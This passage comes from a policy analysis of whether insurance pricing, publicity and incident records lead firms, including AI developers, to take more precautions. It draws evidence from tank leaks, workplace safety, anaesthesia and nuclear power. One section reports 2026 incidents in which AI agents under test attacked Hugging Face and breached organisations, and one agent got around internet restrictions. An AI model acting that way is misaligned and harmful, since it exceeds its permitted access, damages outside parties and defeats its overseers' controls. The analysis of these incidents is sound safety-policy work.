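Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required old tanks to be upgraded or closed by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 3.95 leaks per 100 sites and Illinois's by 2.42. The difference of 1.53 is 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate, or about 400 fewer leaks a year. Over eight years that is 3,200 leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

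That estimate assumes that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started from a higher rate, so its rate might instead have fallen by the same percentage, to about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. In that case, the switch to private insurance would have prevented roughly 2,000 leaks over eight years, a smaller but still large effect.

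The share of petrol stations still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so a higher closure rate does not explain Michigan's extra improvement. About half of it came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100, compared with a fall from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. They also cut the number of tanks they operated by 16 per cent, while the number in Illinois barely changed. The other half came from closures, because the stations that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leaks than those that closed in Illinois.

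Trout distinguishes how carefully a firm carries out an activity from how much of it the firm does. Private insurance appears to have affected both in Michigan. For an AI developer, taking more care would mean testing a model better, and doing less of the activity would mean withdrawing a model that was too risky to insure.

### How far to trust the tank result

This study rules out selection better than most studies of insurance. Where a state fund existed, nearly every tank owner used it because it was heavily subsidised. Michigan's owners moved to private insurance because the state switched, not because they were unusually careful. The state's reason for switching was not that it expected fewer leaks, since its consultants had forecast more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

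Private insurance might have encouraged owners to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised the premium. The study has no hard data on concealment, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. Failing to report a suspected leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day, and an insurer could cancel the cover of an owner who had concealed one. State officials also required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. Since 65 per cent of the Michigan sites operating in 1990 had closed for good by the end of the study, these inspections would have found many hidden leaks.

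Installation dates were missing for 14 per cent of tanks in Michigan, 53 per cent in Illinois and 64 per cent in Indiana, so Yin and colleagues had to estimate which of those tanks were in use each year. The missing dates affect the analysis of which sites were open and how old their tanks were, but matter much less for the number of leaks.

The main weakness is that only one state changed its policy. The study's small margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for anything else that might have happened in Michigan around 1995. Michigan also had older tanks, which left it more room to improve as owners replaced them. Some of the improvement may have been due to timing. Tank closures surged in Illinois in 1999, just after the federal deadline, but not in Michigan, which suggests that insurance pushed Michigan's owners to act earlier. Still, Michigan's leak rate stayed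 below Illinois's in most years after the switch, so timing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues call for replication and list nine other states that later closed their funds to new claims.

Besides changing the price of cover, insurers often refused to insure tanks that fell short of the new federal standards, even before those standards became binding on older tanks. Owners who couldn't get cover couldn't lawfully operate unless they were large enough to pass strict tests for insuring themselves. The study can't separate the effect of the premium from the effect of being refused.

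The study's most important limit for AI is that both groups of owners were insured, so it compares insurance that ignored precautions with insurance that rewarded them. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, this is like moving from a flat premium to one that depends on the developer's precautions. The result supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim that insurers can reduce moral hazard, but it leaves open Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that insured firms might still be less careful than uninsured ones.

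For small petrol stations, insurance may well have been better than no insurance, because cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than the station will ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines give such firms too little incentive because they can declare bankruptcy, and that they also ignore rules on how to manage the risk. This argument applies more easily to an AI start-up than to a company that could pay a large judgment.

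### Do careful people buy insurance, or does insurance make them careful?

Surveys of homeowners often find that people with disaster insurance take at least as many precautions as people without it. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral hazard in natural disaster insurance markets*, applied four statistical models to surveys from Germany and the United States, covering two kinds of natural hazard, and found no moral hazard. Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020), in *Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes*, report that people on American coasts who buy wind insurance invest more in protecting their homes against wind.

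Worried people may both buy insurance and protect their homes, which economists call advantageous selection, the opposite of adverse selection. The surveys would then link insurance to precaution even if insurance made every buyer slightly less careful, so these findings don't show that insurance encourages precaution. Statistical models can adjust for differences that the surveys recorded, but people's caution is hard to measure.

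To separate the two explanations, Mol and colleagues ran a simpler version of the flood game online with 2,111 homeowners in Dutch river areas. The yearly chance of a flood was 1 per cent, and each person made one decision about flood-proofing for the next 25 years. The software assigned each person to have no insurance, to have compulsory insurance or to choose whether to insure. Some of the insured also received a premium discount for flood-proofing.

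Among people who could choose whether to insure, those who bought insurance without a discount spent 4,478 units on flood-proofing, while those who declined it spent 3,406. A survey would pick up this kind of gap. But when the software assigned insurance, the insured spent 4,743 units and the uninsured 5,100, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in the first group therefore arose because careful people chose insurance, not because insurance made them careful.

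Mol and colleagues take the second comparison as evidence that there was no moral hazard, but the experiment could rule out only a large drop in precaution, not one of the size that theory predicted. Someone who maximised their average winnings would have spent 1,000 units without insurance and nothing with it, so the predicted fall was only 1,000. If spending varied about as much in both groups, the results are compatible with anything from a rise of about 550 units to a fall of about 1,250.

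The experiment also shows that ordinary people behave very differently from the calculating firm in the economic model. Participants with compulsory insurance spent 4,743 units on flood-proofing, even though they had nothing to gain from it on average. More risk-averse people spent more, as did people who thought that others would approve. Those who bought insurance and invested in flood-proofing tended to believe that protective measures work. Trout, by contrast, treats firms as typically risk-neutral. A large developer has lawyers and financial staff to work out what a precaution is worth, so it may behave more like the firm in the model than like a Dutch homeowner.

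The 1,199 people who had a choice about insurance spent an average of about 4,010 units on flood-proofing, even though half of them could get a discount if they bought cover. Those who were never offered insurance spent an average of 5,100. The software assigned people to these groups at random, so a difference in caution is unlikely to explain the gap. Moral hazard isn't an obvious explanation either, since 71 per cent of the people offered insurance turned it down. Perhaps the question about premiums drew their attention to costs, or refusing insurance twice made it easier to refuse flood-proofing. Whatever the reason, an offer of insurance can change behaviour even among people who don't take it up.

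### Discounts and monitoring

Premium discounts also raised spending on flood-proofing in the Dutch experiment. With compulsory insurance, spending rose from 4,743 units without a discount to 5,858 with one, or by about 23 per cent. Among those who had chosen to buy insurance, spending was 6,321 with a discount and 4,478 without one. Each discount equalled the expected reduction in damage, so in principle an insurer could afford to offer it.

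Outside experiments, it is harder to tell what a discount achieves. In the United States, the Community Rating System lowers flood insurance premiums in towns that do more than the federal minimum to limit flood damage. Towns decide whether to take part, so more careful towns may be more likely to join. In Alabama, insurers give discounts for houses built or re-roofed to FORTIFIED, a standard for resisting storms. After Hurricane Sally in 2020, owners of these houses filed fewer claims than owners of ordinary ones. That is evidence that the roofs reduce damage, which an insurer needs to know before setting a discount. It doesn't show whether the discount itself reduced damage, because some owners might have fitted the same roof without it, especially since Alabama has given many of them grants.

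Car insurance provides evidence on what happens when insurers can observe precautions directly. Jin and Vasserman, in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American insurer that let customers plug a device into their cars and used the recorded driving to set later premiums. Drivers became about 30 per cent safer while monitored. This figure measures the change in the same drivers' behaviour. Comparing monitored drivers with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect, because safer drivers were more likely to sign up.

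*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) examined American states that made car insurance compulsory and found that the spread of insurance led to more road deaths. This evidence is less direct, because states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect deaths. The two studies are still compatible, because insurance can reduce drivers' care when the insurer sees little of how they drive, and a device that records their driving can restore some of that care.

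### From petrol stations to AI developers

The evidence supports the economic model's prediction that insurance prices can change the precautions firms take when insurers can observe those precautions and know how much they reduce risk. Michigan's insurers could establish a tank's age and material, and engineers understood corrosion well enough to predict which tanks would leak. Yin and colleagues cite a study of several hundred Californian sites in which more than three-quarters of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much passing a particular safety test reduces the chance of a serious AI accident.

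Such evidence is hard to collect for frontier AI because there are few developers. Michigan had about 26,000 sites and hundreds of leaks a year. If five developers each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, together they would cause 0.4 catastrophes on average over eight years. Insurance as effective as Michigan's would reduce that to about 0.3, and neither an insurer nor a researcher could detect the difference. They would have to study smaller incidents or near misses and hope that whatever prevents those also prevents catastrophes.

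The sums also differ. In Michigan, replacing a tank a year early cost about as much as it saved in premiums, so even a modest premium could change an owner's decision. A developer is unlikely to delay a frontier model because of a premium, but insurers might have more influence over cheaper measures, such as better logs or an outside test, where a discount could cover much of the cost.

Michigan's owners had little choice about buying insurance. A frontier developer without such a legal duty could respond to an unwelcome price by insuring itself. The homeowner studies offer little reassurance about the developers that do buy full cover. Homeowners seem to keep taking precautions partly because they are worried about their own houses, whereas the victims of an AI accident may be strangers to the developer. (Tank leaks harm strangers too, but they also make the owner's land hard to sell.)

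Deployers are much more like Michigan's tank owners. There are many of them, and some of their precautions are easy to inspect. The insurer of a cold store that uses an AI agent can check whether the pressure alarm is on a separate circuit that the agent cannot switch off, and it may already know how often ammonia leaks cause claims. A discount for that circuit would be fairly similar to a discount for a double-walled tank. The discount would affect the developer only indirectly, for example if cold stores began to prefer models that their insurers charged less to cover.

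## What firms do after harms are published

News of an accident can reach every firm in an industry, including those that an insurer can't influence because it doesn't cover them. The news might change firms' behaviour by making managers fear that the press will name their own company next, or by teaching them how to avoid the same accident. The best evidence on fear comes from American workplaces, while studies of airlines and rocket launches deal with learning.

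### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. Each release described the violations and implied that the employer was putting workers in danger. Local newspapers often ran the story.

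In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this threshold to measure the effect of the publicity. A plant with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is much more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA never announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim just below it, and officials said that inspectors calculated penalties by a set method. If nearby firms behaved differently depending on whether the plant's penalty was above or below the threshold, publicity is the likely reason.

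An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), sets out the calculation. OSHA's regional offices didn't strictly follow the rule of issuing a press release when a penalty was above a threshold, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. When inspectors later visited other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, they found 0.45 fewer violations on average if the original penalty had been above the threshold. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each release issued. Workplaces near a plant whose penalty fell just below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so the reduction was 73 per cent. It appeared quickly and lasted for the three years that Johnson tracked.

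The direction of this effect is better established than its size. A simpler estimate in the same draft found 0.63 fewer violations, and dividing that by 0.26 would mean that press releases eliminated all violations. But Johnson found no effect at arbitrary thresholds where OSHA's policy didn't change. Before 2009, there was an effect at $40,000 only in the two regions that already used that threshold.

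Serious accidents seem to have fallen too. Crossing the threshold reduced inspections triggered by a death, or by three or more workers going to hospital, by an estimated 47 per cent among neighbouring workplaces in the same sector. This estimate must be too high, because only about a quarter of the penalties above the threshold produced an extra press release, so each release would have had to prevent more serious accidents than would have happened without it. A smaller effect is plausible, but the result was only just statistically significant.

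In the published version, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The figure in the 2017 draft was 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 km, and Johnson warned that this was probably a substantial underestimate. In slides on the study, Johnson (2022) reports effects up to 50 km away. OSHA still needs inspections, because without them it would have had nothing to publish.

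Managers might have reacted because they feared publicity or because the story reminded them that OSHA was active. Johnson found that other kinds of violation fell at least as much as those described in the press release, which suggests that managers weren't simply learning what inspectors were looking for. The plants that OSHA publicised also seemed to improve more than plants with nearly identical penalties and no press release, although that sample was small.

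Much of the pressure to improve appears to have come from workers. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong, even if their own staff were not unionised, but did not improve where unions were weak. Customers sometimes reacted too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

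AI companies already get plenty of press coverage, but it is less clear who can use it to put pressure on them. In the workplaces Johnson studied, the people with bargaining power were often the ones at risk. Skilled AI researchers can threaten to leave, but the victims of an AI accident will mostly be strangers to them. The effect of publicity may be weakening even in ordinary workplaces, because unions and local newspapers have both declined, as the American Economic Association notes.

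Johnson also found no effect on workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones. The owner of a cold store may likewise take little notice of an AI failure at a law firm, even if both use the same model. OSHA was also revealing violations that few people knew about, whereas an incident database compiled from press reports mostly repeats published news.

### Learning from accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted accidents and lesser events that affected safety or could have, including near misses. Airlines with more of these events in the previous three years later had fewer, after adjusting for differences such as size, age and profitability. The effect was small, with each additional recent event associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

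The variety of causes seemed to matter more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes given in official investigation reports into 23 types and measured how varied the causes of each event were. An airline one standard deviation above the average on this measure had about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures.

One airline executive described two accidents that happened within a year. A pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on another plane's engines, which lost their oil in flight. Each looked like an individual mistake, but together they led the airline to notice that its emphasis on leaving on time was making everybody hurry. AI incident records would need this kind of detail about how a company works for other developers to learn as much from them.

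This benefit did not extend to the largest airlines. Among airlines with many types of aircraft, event rates fell as the whole industry accumulated flying experience. That might mean they learned from other airlines' accidents, which is what a shared database is supposed to encourage. But the measure of industry experience was the total distance flown by all airlines, which also rises as technology and regulation improve.

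In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) similarly found that organisations that launch rockets and satellites learned more from failed launches than from successful ones.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) describes a statistical problem that calls for caution about both results. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts at a task with a constant 1 per cent chance of failure, so no learning could take place. When they applied the usual method, which predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and failures, they still found strong evidence of learning.

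This happens because failure appears to become more likely as successes accumulate. If the record is divided into stretches that each end with a failure, the failure always comes when the stretch's count of successes is highest. The true failure rate is constant, so the calculation cancels out this apparent rise by treating each past failure as making later ones less likely. The usual significance test is also unreliable for running totals of this kind. In the simulations, nearly half of results looked significant, when only 5 per cent should have.

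Bennett and Snyder list both the airline study and the launch study among those using similar methods, but didn't re-analyse either. The launch study seems more exposed to their criticism because it used running totals. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, and their finding about varied causes doesn't depend on the number of past events in the same way. When Bennett and Snyder applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical failures led to improvement.

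Interviews with managers also suggest that learning from failure is uncommon. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. As a result, she writes, staff leave many failures unreported. Publicity that frightens managers could therefore reduce the information that would help them learn.

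### How long the lesson lasts

A permanent record is most useful if people would otherwise forget. The three-year effect in Johnson's study suggests that managers can remember for a while without one, but his data don't show when the effect ended. Haunschild and Sullivan assumed that experience fades, and gave an event from three years earlier a third of the weight of one from the previous year, but they didn't measure forgetting. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations lost knowledge from success faster than knowledge from failure.

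Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured how quickly households forget floods by tracking flood insurance purchases across the United States. In the year after a large regional flood, purchases in the flooded communities rose by about 9 per cent. They then fell steadily, and the increase was gone after about nine years. Purchases rose about a third as much in communities that had escaped the flood but watched the same local television stations.

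A household that knew its area's whole flood history would change its estimate of flood risk only slightly after one more flood, and a few dry years wouldn't make that change fade. Gallagher found that people's behaviour fitted a model in which they forget earlier floods or never learn about them.

A permanent record of AI incidents may not stop people from forgetting them. Governments already keep records of American floods, and households forget the floods anyway. A record is more likely to help if somebody has to consult it before making a decision. Michigan's tank insurers did this when they charged more after a past leak. A bank that required its staff to search an incident database before buying an AI product would put similar pressure on the seller.

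Another approach is to make the information hard to avoid. Ohio required factories and other facilities to post visible signs wherever they discharged polluted water. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?*, a preliminary study, estimates that violations fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8 per cent. Perhaps many facilities were only slightly over their legal limits and could comply with small cuts. If so, counting violations would greatly exaggerate the environmental benefit, and a count of AI incidents could mislead in the same way.

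### Companies named in an audit of face analysis

In an early AI example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender from photographs. All three companies' software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had responded, and added two more companies.

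| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit all improved greatly and did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had left out. This suggests that being named mattered. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might also have improved, from a worse starting point. The technology was also advancing quickly, and some of the changes could already have been under way.

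Even so, the audit had advantages over a typical incident report. Each company could compare its score with its rivals' scores, and the auditors could repeat the test to see whether the problem remained. Fixing it probably required better training data and a new version of the software, which these companies could afford. The result is weaker evidence about whether publicity would persuade a developer to delay its most valuable product.

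### Responses to recorded AI incidents

Most recorded AI incidents don't produce such a clear response. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable company to blame didn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether and how anyone responded depended heavily on who built the system, who was harmed and how serious the harm was.

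The study counts public responses, so it would miss a fault that a developer fixed quietly and would include a company statement that changed nothing. Neither kind of response shows how much a company spent on safety.

Share prices might show how much investors expect an incident to cost a company. An event study compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected from general market movements. There seems to be no solid event study of AI incidents. One faulty AI product may be too small a part of a company the size of Google to move its share price noticeably, and privately held developers have no daily share price to study.

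Most claims that databases themselves influence developers are made without evidence. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write that public databases put pressure on AI providers to monitor their systems and accept responsibility, but they don't measure that pressure. They also acknowledge that collecting incidents doesn't produce learning by itself.

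Even without frightening developers, a database could still help by telling them about problems they hadn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of cases and automated monitors caught the rest. But a developer can collect such reports privately, so they don't demonstrate the value of a public record.

McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, makes the most direct claim of success. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he says the database has enabled thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build better and safer systems, but he does not estimate how much safer the systems became or how much anybody spent. He also says that eight years after he began work on the project, companies and governments have not built the network of shared incident data he had hoped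 for.

McGregor blames the companies' reluctance largely on the legal risk of keeping such records. He cites, as an example, a March 2026 trial in which a jury held Meta and Google liable over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He recommends that companies' lawyers turn internal incident reports into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could help engineers prevent repeated failures, but rivals couldn't learn from reports that stayed secret.

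### OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

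Both developers then accepted substantial costs. Anthropic said in August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, that is $75 million a year. The $600,000 premium in the cold-storage example would cover about three days of that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) also reports that the company halted external cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

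OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it also held back its largest planned run of one type of training until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked that decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer.

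These changes came soon after the incidents, but other events may also have contributed. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down even if the Hugging Face attack had never become public.

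Press attention probably had some influence, since Hugging Face had told the public about the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents. Anthropic's disclosure two weeks later resembles the pattern in Johnson's study, where publicity about one firm changed the behaviour of others in the same industry. The timing alone can't show that Anthropic acted because of OpenAI's experience.

Regulators may also have influenced the developers. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. That investigation could have encouraged caution in August. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the attack in September, too late to explain the August pauses. There is little public evidence that customers demanded the changes, and neither developer appears to have published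 an estimate of what the incidents cost it.

No published account of these decisions appears to credit an insurer or an incident database. Either could have had some influence that wasn't made public, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need a database to learn what had happened. A database might matter more to a smaller developer that had no such incident and was deciding whether to let its own agents use the internet during tests.

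## Industries where insurers and shared records reduced harm

In the early 1980s, anaesthesia seriously injured so few patients that an individual American anaesthetist was unlikely to see enough cases to notice a pattern. Malpractice insurers did have enough cases, because every lawsuit left them with a detailed file. An AI developer whose agents attack another company, by contrast, usually finds out within days.

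Anaesthetists' insurance premiums were rising sharply, which gave them a financial reason to want closed claims studied. Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, recalls that they made up 3 per cent of insured doctors but accounted for 11 per cent of the money paid to injured patients.

### From malpractice files to monitors

In the mid-1980s, James Holzer was director of loss prevention at CRICO, the captive insurer for Harvard Medical School's affiliated hospitals. He asked the hospitals' heads of anaesthesia to reduce claims by dealing with their causes. Jeffrey Cooper, who served on the committee they set up, describes this as unusual for the time. In *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, a letter to the trade magazine PSQH, he writes that doctors' organisations and insurers generally responded to malpractice costs by fighting claims hard and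 lobbying for limits on payouts.

The committee reviewed CRICO's closed claims and concluded that the most important common failing was inadequate monitoring of the patient. Its modest remedy required anaesthetists to stay in the room and check blood pressure routinely, which most already did. The committee left out the pulse oximeter, a device that shines light through the skin to measure oxygen in the blood, because it expected influential older colleagues to object. That decision nearly split the committee. According to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), the department made the rules compulsory at nine teaching hospitals and did not meet the resistance it had feared.

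Captive insurers are thought to put little pressure on their owners, and Trout would bar frontier AI developers from using pure captives to meet any insurance mandate. CRICO is a counterexample, though its influence seems to have come at least as much from its claims files and direct access to department heads as from any power over price.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) was meanwhile collecting claim files nationally through its Closed Claims Project, which it started in 1984. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's notice *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986) describes how doctor-owned insurers and St. Paul, a large commercial insurer, gave the project access to their records. Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and copied details of each claim onto a standard form. A typical file held the hospital record, statements from the staff, expert opinions and the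 amount paid. Project investigators then checked the volunteers' judgements about what had caused the injury and whether the care had been adequate.

By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers. The ASA paid for the whole project, and the database left out the names of doctors, patients, hospitals and insurers.

Of the first 900 claims, 14 involved young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during surgery under spinal anaesthesia, an emergency few anaesthetists would have met even once. Six patients died and eight suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had treated them properly by the standards of the day. The reviewers suspected that ordinary chest compressions sent too little blood to the brain in these patients, and recommended giving adrenaline early. Later case reports supported the reviewers.

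*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) covers 1,541 claims, of which 522 involved breathing problems. Patients died or suffered brain damage in 85 per cent of those 522, and reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72 per cent of the outcomes. In 94 cases, staff had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. A capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, shows that mistake quickly because almost no carbon dioxide comes back from the stomach. In a related study, *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers thought that an oximeter and a capnograph together might have prevented 93 per cent of the accidents they considered preventable by extra monitoring. The accidents they judged preventable this way cost 11 times as much to settle as the others.

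These percentages are probably too high, because the reviewers already knew that the patient had been harmed, and an accident looks easier to prevent once the outcome is known. But the ranking mattered more than the exact percentages for deciding what to require, and breathing ranked first by a wide margin.

The ASA later required oximeters during surgery and in the recovery room, and carbon dioxide measurement to confirm that the breathing tube was in the right place. Cheney says the project's findings were the only substantial national evidence available to the committee that wrote the standards, but he doesn't claim that the committee would have done nothing without them.

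### Discounts for using the monitors

Insurers began to reward use of the new equipment before the project had published its main findings on breathing. In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved an agreement between the state's anaesthetists and its malpractice underwriting association, which offered discounts of 15 to 20 per cent to those who followed the ASA's monitoring standards and used both devices. The association also moved participants into cheaper risk classes as claims fell. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that by July 1990 a participant paid about $13,800 a year after the discount, compared with the $24,268 an anaesthetist in the old class would have paid.

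Before the agreement, the association received six to eight claims a year for injuries caused by lack of oxygen. Between January 1988 and February 1990 it received two, compared with the 13 to 17 expected at the old rate. The association attributed one of the two to faulty equipment.

The agreement may not explain the whole drop in claims. Patients often take a year or more to sue, so some of the claims normally expected in early 1988 would have come from operations carried out before the agreement. Participants had also volunteered, so they may already have been more careful than other anaesthetists, like the Dutch homeowners who chose to buy flood insurance.

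A comparison across states casts some doubt on how much the discount mattered. Texas's insurer offered 6 per cent off premiums, later raised this to 25 per cent, and reported fewer and less severe claims. Louisiana's insurer made oximeters compulsory. But Colorado's insurer had guidelines with no discount and no obligation to follow them, and it also reported fewer claims and cut its premiums. Perhaps anaesthetists needed to know which precaution worked more than they needed persuading, since they would want a device that prevents the worst accident of their careers even without a discount.

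The discounts may still have sped up the change, and the threat of losing cover may have had a larger effect. A California insurer wrote in APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* that anaesthetists had recognised they would have to help control their own losses to remain insurable.

### Did fewer patients die?

Deaths and brain damage made up 56 per cent of anaesthesia claims from the 1970s but 31 per cent of those from the early 1990s. Cheney points out that this share could fall without any drop in severe injuries if patients made more claims for minor ones. But minor claims would have had to nearly triple, and there is little sign that they did. In *Far Fewer Closed Claims Available*, a letter to the foundation's newsletter, he complained that insurers no longer had enough new anaesthesia claims to make a reviewer's visit worthwhile.

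The pattern of claims is also consistent with the monitors having helped. Claims for inadequate breathing and misplaced tubes, which an oximeter or capnograph can reveal, became less common. Claims for difficulty inserting the tube, which neither device prevents, stayed about as common as before. Cheney stresses, however, that closed claims can't prove what caused the change.

Anaesthetists' claims record began improving relative to other doctors' before the standards. According to St. Paul's figures in Wood's *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (1986), claims against all doctors became 76 per cent more frequent between 1979 and 1985, while those against anaesthetists rose more slowly. Premiums for doctors in general were also falling in some places by 1990, so the fall in anaesthetists' premiums overstates their own improvement. Their share of total claims costs is a better measure. APSF's *Anesthesiologists’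 Malpractice Premiums Declining* puts anaesthesia at 3.6 per cent of St. Paul's claims costs, about the same as its share of the number of claims, which means the average anaesthesia claim no longer cost more than the average claim against other doctors.

Estimates of the improvement in anaesthesia death rates range from fortyfold to almost none. Fierce Healthcare's *Anesthesiologists score a win in malpractice fight* repeats a Wall Street Journal figure that deaths fell from one in 5,000 patients to one in 200,000. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* finds that most published studies show a two- or threefold improvement since the 1980s. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed death rates from 1966 to 2000 and concluded that they had stayed fairly stable in recent decades, though differing definitions of an anaesthetic death made comparison difficult.

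Randomised trials of the oximeter are also discouraging. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* covers five trials with 22,992 patients. Staff with oximeters detected and corrected low oxygen more often, but their patients had as many complications and deaths as patients monitored without the device. In one trial, 10 per cent of patients with the device had complications, compared with 9.4 per cent of those without it.

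These trials can rule out a large effect on common complications, but they provide little evidence about anaesthetic deaths. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, it would have killed about two of the 22,992 patients across both groups. Harvard's record has the same weakness. In more than a million operations between 1976 and 1988, its hospitals had eight major accidents that a reviewer judged preventable, only one of them after the 1985 standards. At the earlier rate, there would have been two or three after the standards, so chance could easily explain the difference.

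The Closed Claims Project and the insurers clearly helped to change what anaesthetists did, and the change in claims suggests that this prevented some catastrophic injuries. The number is unknown, and use of the monitors was spreading anyway. The evidence therefore doesn't support the stronger claim by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, that the project helped to drive a sharp reduction in deaths.

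### Nuclear power's layers of cover

American nuclear operators face a risk much closer to the $10 billion accident in the earlier example. In the 1950s, private insurers would not sell enough coverage for a major release of radiation, and companies would not build reactors without it. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and in 2024 extended it for another 40 years.

The operator of each large US nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any harm beyond that.

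The shared layer gives an operator almost no private reason to be careful, because an operator whose reactor fails owes no more per reactor than any other operator, and its own contribution is only about 1 per cent of the total. But it does give every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the industry. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on American nuclear safety *Hostages of Each Other*, referring to more than shared insurance costs. Another serious accident could have turned the public and the regulator against all the operators.

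American Nuclear Insurers also sends engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts each premium according to what they find. It holds part of the premiums in a reserve and, after about ten years, returns whatever has not been spent on claims. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, John Gudgel treats nuclear insurers as private regulators, and the inspections are the best reason for doing so. The premiums themselves give owners only a weak incentive to improve safety, because avoiding a single unplanned shutdown is worth more to them than any plausible discount. A site's liability premium is about a million dollars a year, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about that much in a day.

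### What operators did after Three Mile Island

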